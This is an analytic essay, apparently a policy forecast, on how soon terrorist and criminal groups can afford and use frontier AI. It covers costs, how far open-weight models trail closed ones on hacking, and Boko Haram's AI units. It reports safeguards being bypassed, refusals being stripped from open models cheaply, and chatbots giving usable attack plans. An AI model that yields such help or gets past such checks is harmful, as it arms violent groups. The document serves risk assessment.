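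Running a model can cost very little. The research organization Epoch AI found that one top gaming graphics card, sold for under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent. Epoch AI's data end in August 2025. It also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real work may be longer.

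The largest open-weight models don't fit on a gaming card. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the size of their weights as about a terabyte, so a group would need about sixteen 80-gigabyte data-center chips to run one. At Denain and Wu's rental prices, that is $24 to $48 an hour, or $210,000 to $420,000 for a year of continuous use. Few groups would need a model for that long, and they can stop paying when the job is done.

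### What armed and criminal groups can spend

The 9/11 Commission found that the September 11 plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, and reported a CIA estimate that al-Qaeda had been spending about $30 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that the ransomware gang Conti extorted at least $180 million in 2021. Researchers at King's College London put the Islamic State's revenue in 2014 at up to $1.9 billion.

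| Expense | Approximate cost | Smallest budget that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^26 operations | $120 million to $560 million | The Islamic State's revenue in 2014, or Conti's in 2021 at the low end |
| Large open-weight model, running all year | $210,000 to $420,000 | The September 11 plot |
| Gaming card that runs a smaller model | Under $2,500 | One person's savings |
| Small adaptation of an existing model | $20 to $110 in computing | One person's savings |

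The first row overstates how feasible training is. The Islamic State had to pay fighters and administer cities, and Conti's members expected a share of the proceeds. The relevant budget is what a group would spend on training, which for most groups is a small part of their income.

### How long a price takes to fall

If a cost C shrinks by a factor g every year, then after t years it is C divided by g^t. Setting that equal to a budget B and solving for t gives the number of years until the group can afford it:

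**t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)**

An organization that can spend $1 million could afford a training run that costs $100 million today once the cost falls by a factor of 100. If the computing needed for the same result falls sixfold every year, that would take ln(100) / ln(6), or about 2.6 years.

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single scale of capability. It then uses families of Meta's Llama models, in which the larger and smaller versions share the same methods, to estimate how much extra computing raises capability. It attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods and data. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama family is used, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Limiting the analysis to the models that made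 the best use of their computing raised the central estimate to ninefold.

Other estimates are spread almost as widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found yearly falls of 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. It tracked the models that reached each level of performance with the least computing and included improvements made after the main stage of training.

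The chips used for machine learning have also doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, according to research cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025). That is a factor of about 1.4 a year, to be multiplied by g. The table applies both factors to a fall in cost from $100 million to $1 million.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the rate | Years, efficiency alone | Years, with cheaper chips |
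|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | Models from 2012 to 2023 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 1.1 | 1.0 |

So the same calculation gives anything from one year to nearly five, and without efficiency gains, only cheaper chips would bring the cost down. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that efficiency is improving very fast but says the estimates rest on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions. A forecaster should give a range of dates, and I would not trust a range narrower than a couple of years.

 

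*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which one design saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. An organization with $1 million may therefore see slower gains than the frontier data suggest, so the lower rates in the table are safer to use for it.

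Errors in C and B matter less than errors in g, but a tenfold error in either one still shifts the date by about 1.3 years at sixfold gains and about 2.1 years at threefold gains. Counting all of a developer's research computing instead of only the final run could easily make a tenfold difference. Which figure is right depends on how much a latecomer can copy. Denain and Wu looked for evidence that companies behind the frontier spend less on experiments, and found it for MiniMax but not for Z.ai, both Chinese companies. Salaries don't fall when algorithms improve, so the formula should be applied only to computing costs, with staff costs added afterwards.

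Few armed groups will ever train a large model, even for $1 million. Falling training costs matter to them mainly because more companies can then train a model of a given ability, and only one of those companies has to release the weights for armed groups to get them. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over roughly a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, each a small fraction of what OpenAI spent. Narrow models are an exception because they can take far less computation to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations, a millionth of the 10^26 in Kaplan's figure.

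### How fast running costs fall

The formula also works for running costs, with a different g. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running models on whole tests of science, mathematics and programming. For the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell fivefold to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition between sellers and for cheaper chips, they attributed about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms.

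Earlier research had found price declines of ninefold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they counted the full price of running the test. Recent models often write out long reasoning before they answer, so a low price per token can still add up to a large bill. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds that developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. The price of running it then falls faster than the underlying efficiency improves.

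OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. A group that could afford $30 per task would wait 2 to 2.9 years if prices fell at the fivefold to tenfold annual rate. That rate already includes the effect of cheaper chips, so adding them separately would count them twice. The wait could be very different for another level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. At those rates, the same hundredfold drop would take anywhere from 16 months to almost nine years.

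Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning. A group that always needs the best model will therefore pay more each year, even as last year's level of ability becomes cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that tasks which take people longer also require more tokens from an AI agent, so a group may be able to afford a model for an hour's work long before it can afford the same model for a job that would take an expert weeks.

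### When the leaders' advantage matters

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two consequences of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys better performance, which helps the leaders as well. In their example, large investors discover a new capability first. Companies with moderate budgets can train a model with the same capability later, and individuals later still, by which time the large investors have better models.

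The example assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, but the leaders' spending has grown. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of frontier training runs had risen twofold to threefold a year for eight years. Suppose the leaders' spending grows 2.4-fold a year, a follower's stays flat, and efficiency improves sixfold a year for both. The follower still improves, but each year it falls about four months further behind.

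Whether that gap protects anyone depends on how the capability is used. The access effect matters most when a capability becomes dangerous at a fixed level. A model that can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure remains just as dangerous when better models exist. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. For such capabilities, the forecaster needs to estimate when the fixed level becomes affordable, because the leaders' progress beyond it offers little protection.

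The relative level matters more in a contest with defenders. A criminal who uses a year-old model to look for software flaws may find that the software's owner has already used a newer model to find and fix them. But this works only if the defender uses the newer model. A hospital that leaves its systems unpatched for two years gets no benefit from newer models, so an attacker needs only a fixed level of ability to break into them. The leaders' advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Classifiers could identify handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, and after that a bigger budget could improve accuracy very little.

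### The argument over capital

Kreps (2021) argued in *Democratizing Harm* that AI would spread to non-state actors because it requires less capital than missiles or military bases and, unlike nuclear weapons, can be developed without specialized scientific knowledge. Brookings' *Cascading chaos* makes the same comparison with nuclear weapons and adds that AI is often commercially available.

Spending at the frontier seems to contradict her. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about twenty times the Islamic State's revenue in its richest year.

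But Kreps was writing about groups that buy or adapt what others have made. Her examples include drones, phishing and machine-written disinformation, and her evidence on prices is the falling cost of using a trained model to classify images. She was right about those costs, and the gaming card makes her case stronger than it was in 2021. Her remark about scientific knowledge holds for adapting a model but not for developing a frontier one, which takes tens of millions of dollars in staff costs alone.

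Both positions can be correct because, by Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An analyst should therefore rate the financial intensity of training as very high, of running the newest models on long tasks as moderate, and of adapting or running an older open-weight model as low. For most groups, when they can afford a capability will depend less on their budgets than on when somebody else makes the weights available.

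## Estimating how long access stays restricted

Published estimates of the access lag range from about three to ten months. Some of this variation reflects real differences between kinds of task, but much of it comes from which tests researchers choose and how they calculate the lag.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually start from a test that many models have taken. For any score s, the lag is:

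**lag(s) = date an open-weight model first reached s − date a closed model first reached s**

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reached several of o1-preview's scores, on January 20, 2025. The lag at those scores was 4.3 months.

The formula works only for scores that an open-weight model has already reached. The newest closed models have set scores that no open-weight model has matched, and those lags are still growing. If an analyst leaves out these unfinished lags and sorts the rest by the closed model's release date, recent lags will look short because the only recent scores left are those that were matched quickly. The first adopters of suicide bombing made adoption look fast for the same reason. Sorting by the open-weight model's release date avoids this bias.

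In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In October 2025 it had reported three months and about 7 points. The forecasting rule uses the lag in months, because points don't convert to months at a fixed rate. For example, GPT-5.5 scored roughly 8 points higher than GPT-5, but OpenAI released it more than eight months later. Most of that rise came after GPT-5.1, which was released about three months after GPT-5 and scored almost the same.

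The estimated lag for a single model is much less certain than the average lag. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, which suggests a lag of five months. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that interval would put it at least eight months behind, while a score at the top would put it level with the best closed model of the same month. The intervals for closed models are skewed in the same direction, so some of the error probably cancels out.

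Open-weight models also differ in how far they trail the closed frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. A forecaster should use the smaller number, because a group needs only one capable model.

### The British and American assessments

The most detailed study of how much open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability is the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released over the previous year.

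One part of the study used 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight called for an expert with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

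The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack on its own. The main one imitates a company network of about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in sequence, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even when it was new.

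The study's headline lag of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to the better of the two models. This lag is still shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The institute gives its range results less weight than its narrow-task results, because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The ranges also had no defenders. The institute didn't adjust its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns against applying the results to abilities other than hacking.

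The open-weight models were cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

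*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published the same month by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which makes the lag in hacking four months. Across all subjects, GLM-5.2 was closer to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so its general lag was six months.

To compare models that took different tests, the center uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On the resulting scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

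**ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)**

The two governments' findings agree, which is reassuring because their hacking tests were mostly different. But both tested the same model at nearly the same time, so their results provide little evidence about how the lag varies between releases.

### Why the estimates differ

A model can score higher on a test whose questions are public because its developers trained it on similar questions or accidentally left the test questions in the training data. An analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see. The longer figure may be somewhat too high, because researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower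 the scores.

The American results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, rewriting software in another language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
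| ExploitBench, attacking known flaws | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Tuning to public tests can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 also did badly on ExploitBench, which is public. Test difficulty also matters, because scores bunched near the top hide differences in ability. All four models scored above 90 percent on GPQA Diamond.

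The gap also depends on the length of the task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the British institute's narrow tasks and nearly seven on its ranges. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by how long a human would need for the hardest tasks a model can manage, and found open-weight models about 5.7 months behind. Results depend on how much computing the researchers allow. With two million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks that would take a human about 3.1 hours, and with ten million, 10.5 hours. A criminal who uses more computing than the testers did may get more out of an open-weight model than its score suggests.

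Open-weight developers have paid less attention to some skills than others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled furniture. An average lag across skills can therefore be wrong by several months for the ability a particular group wants.

Published comparisons also leave out models that developers have finished but not released, so the true frontier is further ahead than they show. Forecasts of arrival dates can still be accurate without counting these models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before announcing it, and an open-weight model matches it five months after the announcement, the full lag is eight months, but adding five months to the announcement date still gives the right arrival date. The months before the announcement matter only when someone steals an unreleased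 model, or when a company gives defenders early access to one and they want to know how much time they have.

### Testing the method on Claude Mythos Preview

A recent case can be used to check whether the lag predicts anything. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). It gave the model to selected organizations so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues describe it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software) from start to finish by itself.

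Adding 4 to 7 months to the announcement date gives a window from August 7 to November 7, 2026. The table shows three of the open-weight models released between the announcement and the end of August.

| Model | Weights published | Months after the announcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | 2.3 | 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, against 57.2 for Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3 | July 27 | 3.6 | An average of 17 steps out of 32 in a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models |
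| GLM-5.3 | About August 28 | 4.7 | 54.4 percent on ExploitBench |

*Guardrails Under Test* describes the joint British and American evaluation that produced the Kimi K3 result. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the model's ExploitBench score.

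The forecast was right about building exploits, and the capability arrived near the early end of the window. Z.ai measured its own model, and its setup may have differed from the American center's, so the three-point difference from Mythos Preview means little. Other evidence also supports the conclusion that the capability has arrived. Fasano and colleagues concluded in September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", though Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in how the public sees its rival's releases. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

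The evidence on longer attacks is less clear. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it was behind those of the leading closed models.

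In October, Barry combined several hacking tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Whether that counts as matching Mythos Preview depends on the date used as the starting point. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October to late March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, well before the announcement.

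This was a fair test in one respect, because the British institute published its range before GLM-5.3 existed. The institute had warned that its figures couldn't show whether open-weight models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. But a forecaster in April would have had only the 2025 range of 6 to 10 months, which gives a window from October 2026 to February 2027. GLM-5.3 arrived more than a month before that window.

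The trend is little help in forecasting the next gap because the measures disagree. The British figures for hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's general figure grew from three months to four, and the gap on private benchmarks has grown since early 2025. Open-weight releases are also irregular, and a developer can close a gap quickly by concentrating on it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, and the model more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score in about two months. For a new hacking capability, a sensible range is 3 to 10 months, most likely between 4 and 7. Forecasts for attacks that require long planning should lean towards the later dates.

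Cost would have added no delay for a criminal business in this case. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 320 gigabytes, and eight 80-gigabyte chips could run it. Renting those chips would cost between $12 and $24 an hour at Denain and Wu's prices.

### How much delay safeguards add

After an open-weight model is released, its safeguards add very little delay. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The model's predecessor refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI tried, but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

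Users have also removed refusals from large open-weight models within days of release, according to *Guardrails Under Test*. In one case, reducing a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1 percent cost less than $200. Removing refusals can make a model perform worse, and nobody has shown publicly whether it works on the newest and largest models.

Closed services are harder to misuse. But if their safeguards fail for a particular use, a group can start as soon as the closed model launches, without waiting for open weights.

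Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit, has tried to measure how often models help with terrorist requests. Its researchers listed about 150 ways in which terrorists could misuse AI, tested 26 of them on 27 models, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each prompt was a single question in English, and the researchers didn't follow up or try again after a refusal. They judged whether an answer gave real help by comparing it with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time.

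Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) found that models refused fully in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Refusal rates were around 80 percent for explosives but only about a third for some other weapons. Compliance with requests for the same technical content ranged from 17 to 42 percent depending on the wording. Two models that had been modified to remove their refusals complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

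These averages are weak evidence about closed services, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight. The safest individual models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Developers can therefore train either kind of model to refuse harmful requests, but Falcon3's users can undo that training.

The test probably understates what a persistent user could get, since most people would ask a second question. But it may overstate the danger, because useful text is only part of what an attack requires. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that users in Yemen tried to build missiles with Anthropic's model and failed.

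In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four closed services by posing as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each service to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and ran the test once per service. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that all four services produced feasible plans in less than 12 hours. In every test, safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. None of the information was new, but the services put it together in hours, while the investigators thought the work would otherwise take weeks or months.

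The companies replied that they test their systems continually and have several layers of protection. According to ABC News, all four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, but no one has repeated the tests to check.

Four successes in four attempts is a small sample. If safeguards failed in only half of such attempts, all four would still succeed about 6 percent of the time. The investigators may also have been more skilled than a typical attacker, but they tested each service only once, while a real attacker can keep trying. Safeguards also failed in a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which eight of ten chatbots helped testers posing as teenagers plan attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

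The results for hacking look better for at least one provider. The methods that worked on GLM-5.3 never succeeded against the safeguarded Claude models that Fasano and colleagues tested, even though the government's investigators got past the safeguards on Claude and three other services. Anthropic ran the hacking test on its own product, and that test and the government's used different requests and were months apart. Safeguards can evidently be strong against one use and weak against another, so a forecaster needs a separate estimate for each.

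Safeguards also work better against longer projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider detects misuse and closes the account in 5 percent of sessions. A person who needs two sessions has about a 90 percent chance of finishing on the same account, while someone who needs 50 has about an 8 percent chance (0.95^50). A banned user may be able to open another account, but each ban interrupts the work and may alert the police.

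Closed services are therefore most useful to someone who needs only a few answers. Former members of Boko Haram said they began using AI years ago (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). For a short planning task, a forecaster should assume that access begins when the closed model launches, unless tests show that its safeguards hold for that use. For a hacking campaign that lasts weeks, the date when an open-weight model catches up is usually the better starting point.

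## Judging whether a group can organize itself to use AI

Once a group can get and afford a model, the remaining unknown is how long it will take to adopt it, which depends on the group's organizational capital. Outsiders have to infer organizational capital from indirect signs, and the most useful ones for AI are specialist staff, training, money for accounts and devices, rules on who may use the tools, links to other groups, and tolerance for failure. Until 2026 there was little evidence on any of these, because most research relied on what armed groups and their supporters posted online.

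### The Boko Haram study

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published "God has helped us, and so will AI", a study of how Boko Haram uses frontier models. Boko Haram is a jihadist insurgency in northeastern Nigeria that has split into two rival factions, JAS and the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's network. Crisis Group's *JAS vs. ISWAP* (2024) describes ISWAP as the more bureaucratic of the two.

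Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, ADF Magazine reports. She told France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and that getting people to talk took a lot of trust.

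The interviewees said that foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State came to ISWAP's camps from about 2023 to 2025 to train selected commanders. One session was attended by 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts, taught commanders how to phrase requests and get around refusals, and helped them further online. JAS received training through different jihadist contacts.

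Both factions then set up AI units of five to 20 people each, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The units worked behind the front line, where they asked the models questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders, trained other users and managed paid subscriptions. They used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or the unit and waited for an answer.

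The factions used AI before attacks for planning, logistics, weapons maintenance and explosives, during attacks to adjust tactics, and afterwards to work out what had gone wrong. They also asked it about operational security. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Some said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI remained conventional, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

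All of this evidence comes from recollection. A former commander may credit a chatbot with an improvement that came from practice, or from the foreigners who arrived with the laptops. The Jamestown Foundation reports that foreign expertise has been reshaping the fighting in the region, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of AI. Juelich didn't measure uplift, and HSToday says she doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Interviews can't establish the stronger causal claim in a passage ASIS International quotes, that several AI-assisted improvements together enabled complex operations that would be "impossible with any single enhancement alone".

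The evidence is also getting old. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, the study covers events in 2023 and 2024, and only one former member could speak about 2025. AI companies reply that their safeguards have improved since then. Their models have also become more capable, so the study could overstate or understate what such a group can do today.

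Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews fit his own early findings. Former members of two factions that have fought each other also described much the same arrangements. The study is good evidence that an armed group can build AI into its routines, but it doesn't show how many other groups have done so.

### Reading the indicators

Units of five to 20 people have served whole factions, which suggests that a group needs few specialist staff. Their existing knowledge matters more than their number. In the Lawfare podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich 2026), Juelich said that the factions saw their shortage of technical expertise as their main limitation. The models sometimes gave them false information, so an analyst should ask whether a group already has members who could recognize a wrong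 answer in the relevant field. It also helps if the group is used to having specialists. Adding an AI unit was a small change for both factions. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organization, reports that they already had designated internal units, including a police service with its own informants.

Training matters more when it is repeated and when the trainees teach others. It also competes with whatever else a group is trying to learn. Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, has been learning to use drones from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Tricia Bacon of American University, who recently visited Mogadishu, said in the same podcast that al-Shabaab seemed to lag Boko Haram on AI. She thinks any organization would find it hard to adopt two new technologies at once.

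Money is seldom the deciding factor. A standard chatbot subscription has typically cost about $20 a month, so ten would cost $2,400 a year. An assessor learns more by finding out who can open accounts and pay for them. Boko Haram's units had help from contacts outside Nigeria, and DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that extremists online have shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A group's members also have to be able to go online without being found and killed. Bacon said that al-Shabaab monitors its members' use of phones and the internet because American air strikes have made detection so dangerous.

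Rules that restrict access to AI suggest that a group's leaders take it seriously, though such rules can be mistaken for resistance. Small Wars Journal lists Boko Haram's restrictions among the signs that its leaders valued AI. Juelich explained that the factions rely heavily on coercion and don't trust their foot soldiers, so they also restrict phones and internet access. These rules limit how much a group can get out of AI, since every fighter's question has to go through a few people.

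A group's links to other groups are probably the best single indicator of whether it can organize itself to use AI, as they were for suicide bombing and drones. Juelich infers that the Islamic State has probably given similar training to other affiliates, because it shares technical skills across its provinces. That is plausible, but an analyst should still look for signs that a particular affiliate received the training and kept using it.

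ISWAP had a high tolerance for failure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) records that its commanders reportedly asked a chatbot about a maneuver for getting past a military base's defenses. Eighteen fighters reportedly died practicing it and eight mastered it. Other members died in experiments with explosives, though Juelich couldn't tell whether the AI's advice was wrong or people had misapplied it. An insurgency with camps and many recruits can absorb losses that would wipe out a cell of five. A small cell also risks drawing the police's attention with even a harmless accident.

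These six indicators overlap, so an analyst should not simply add them together. Boko Haram's foreign contacts brought the training, the laptops and some of the accounts, so a single relationship accounts for much of its score. I would look first for a link to an experienced user, then for someone inside the group who can check a model's answers.

### How long adoption took

The study's dates give a rough adoption delay. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and most of the use that the former members described was in 2024. The AI Incident Database provisionally matches the assault that used the practiced maneuver to an attack on November 25, 2024, based on a Nigerian news report that describes a similar attack but doesn't mention AI.

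| Starting point | End point | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 30, 2022 | Regular use, sometime in 2024 | 13 to 25 months |
| First foreign training, sometime in 2023 | Regular use, sometime in 2024 | Up to 24 months, probably about 12 |
| ChatGPT's release, November 30, 2022 | Assault provisionally dated to November 25, 2024 | 24 months |

An insurgency that starts with nothing but has good outside contacts would probably take one to two years to organize itself to use AI. The Islamic State's drone program took somewhat longer, about two and a half years from the first known purchase to routine use.

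This estimate calls for caution because the study documents routine use much better than effective use, and because Boko Haram is a known adopter, so its delay is probably shorter than average. Al-Shabaab shows how misleading it could be to rely on a single adopter. If Bacon is right that the group has not caught up, its delay for operational use had passed three and a half years by September 2026 and was still growing, though she stressed that she doesn't know everything it is doing.

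The delay should be much shorter for the next model, because the units already have accounts and practice in checking answers. For planning advice, a forecaster should allow such a group a few weeks at most. A model that acts autonomously, or that the group must run on its own hardware, requires new skills and would need a separate estimate.

It is harder to say how easily a group could lose the capability. HSToday suggests that with people, devices and rules in place, the capability is more durable than any one member's knowledge. But a unit of five to 20 people has few members to lose. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul because so many of its engineers had been killed, according to Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. A skilled chatbot user is probably easier to replace than an engineer, if the outside trainers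 are still available.

### Reasons to expect little change

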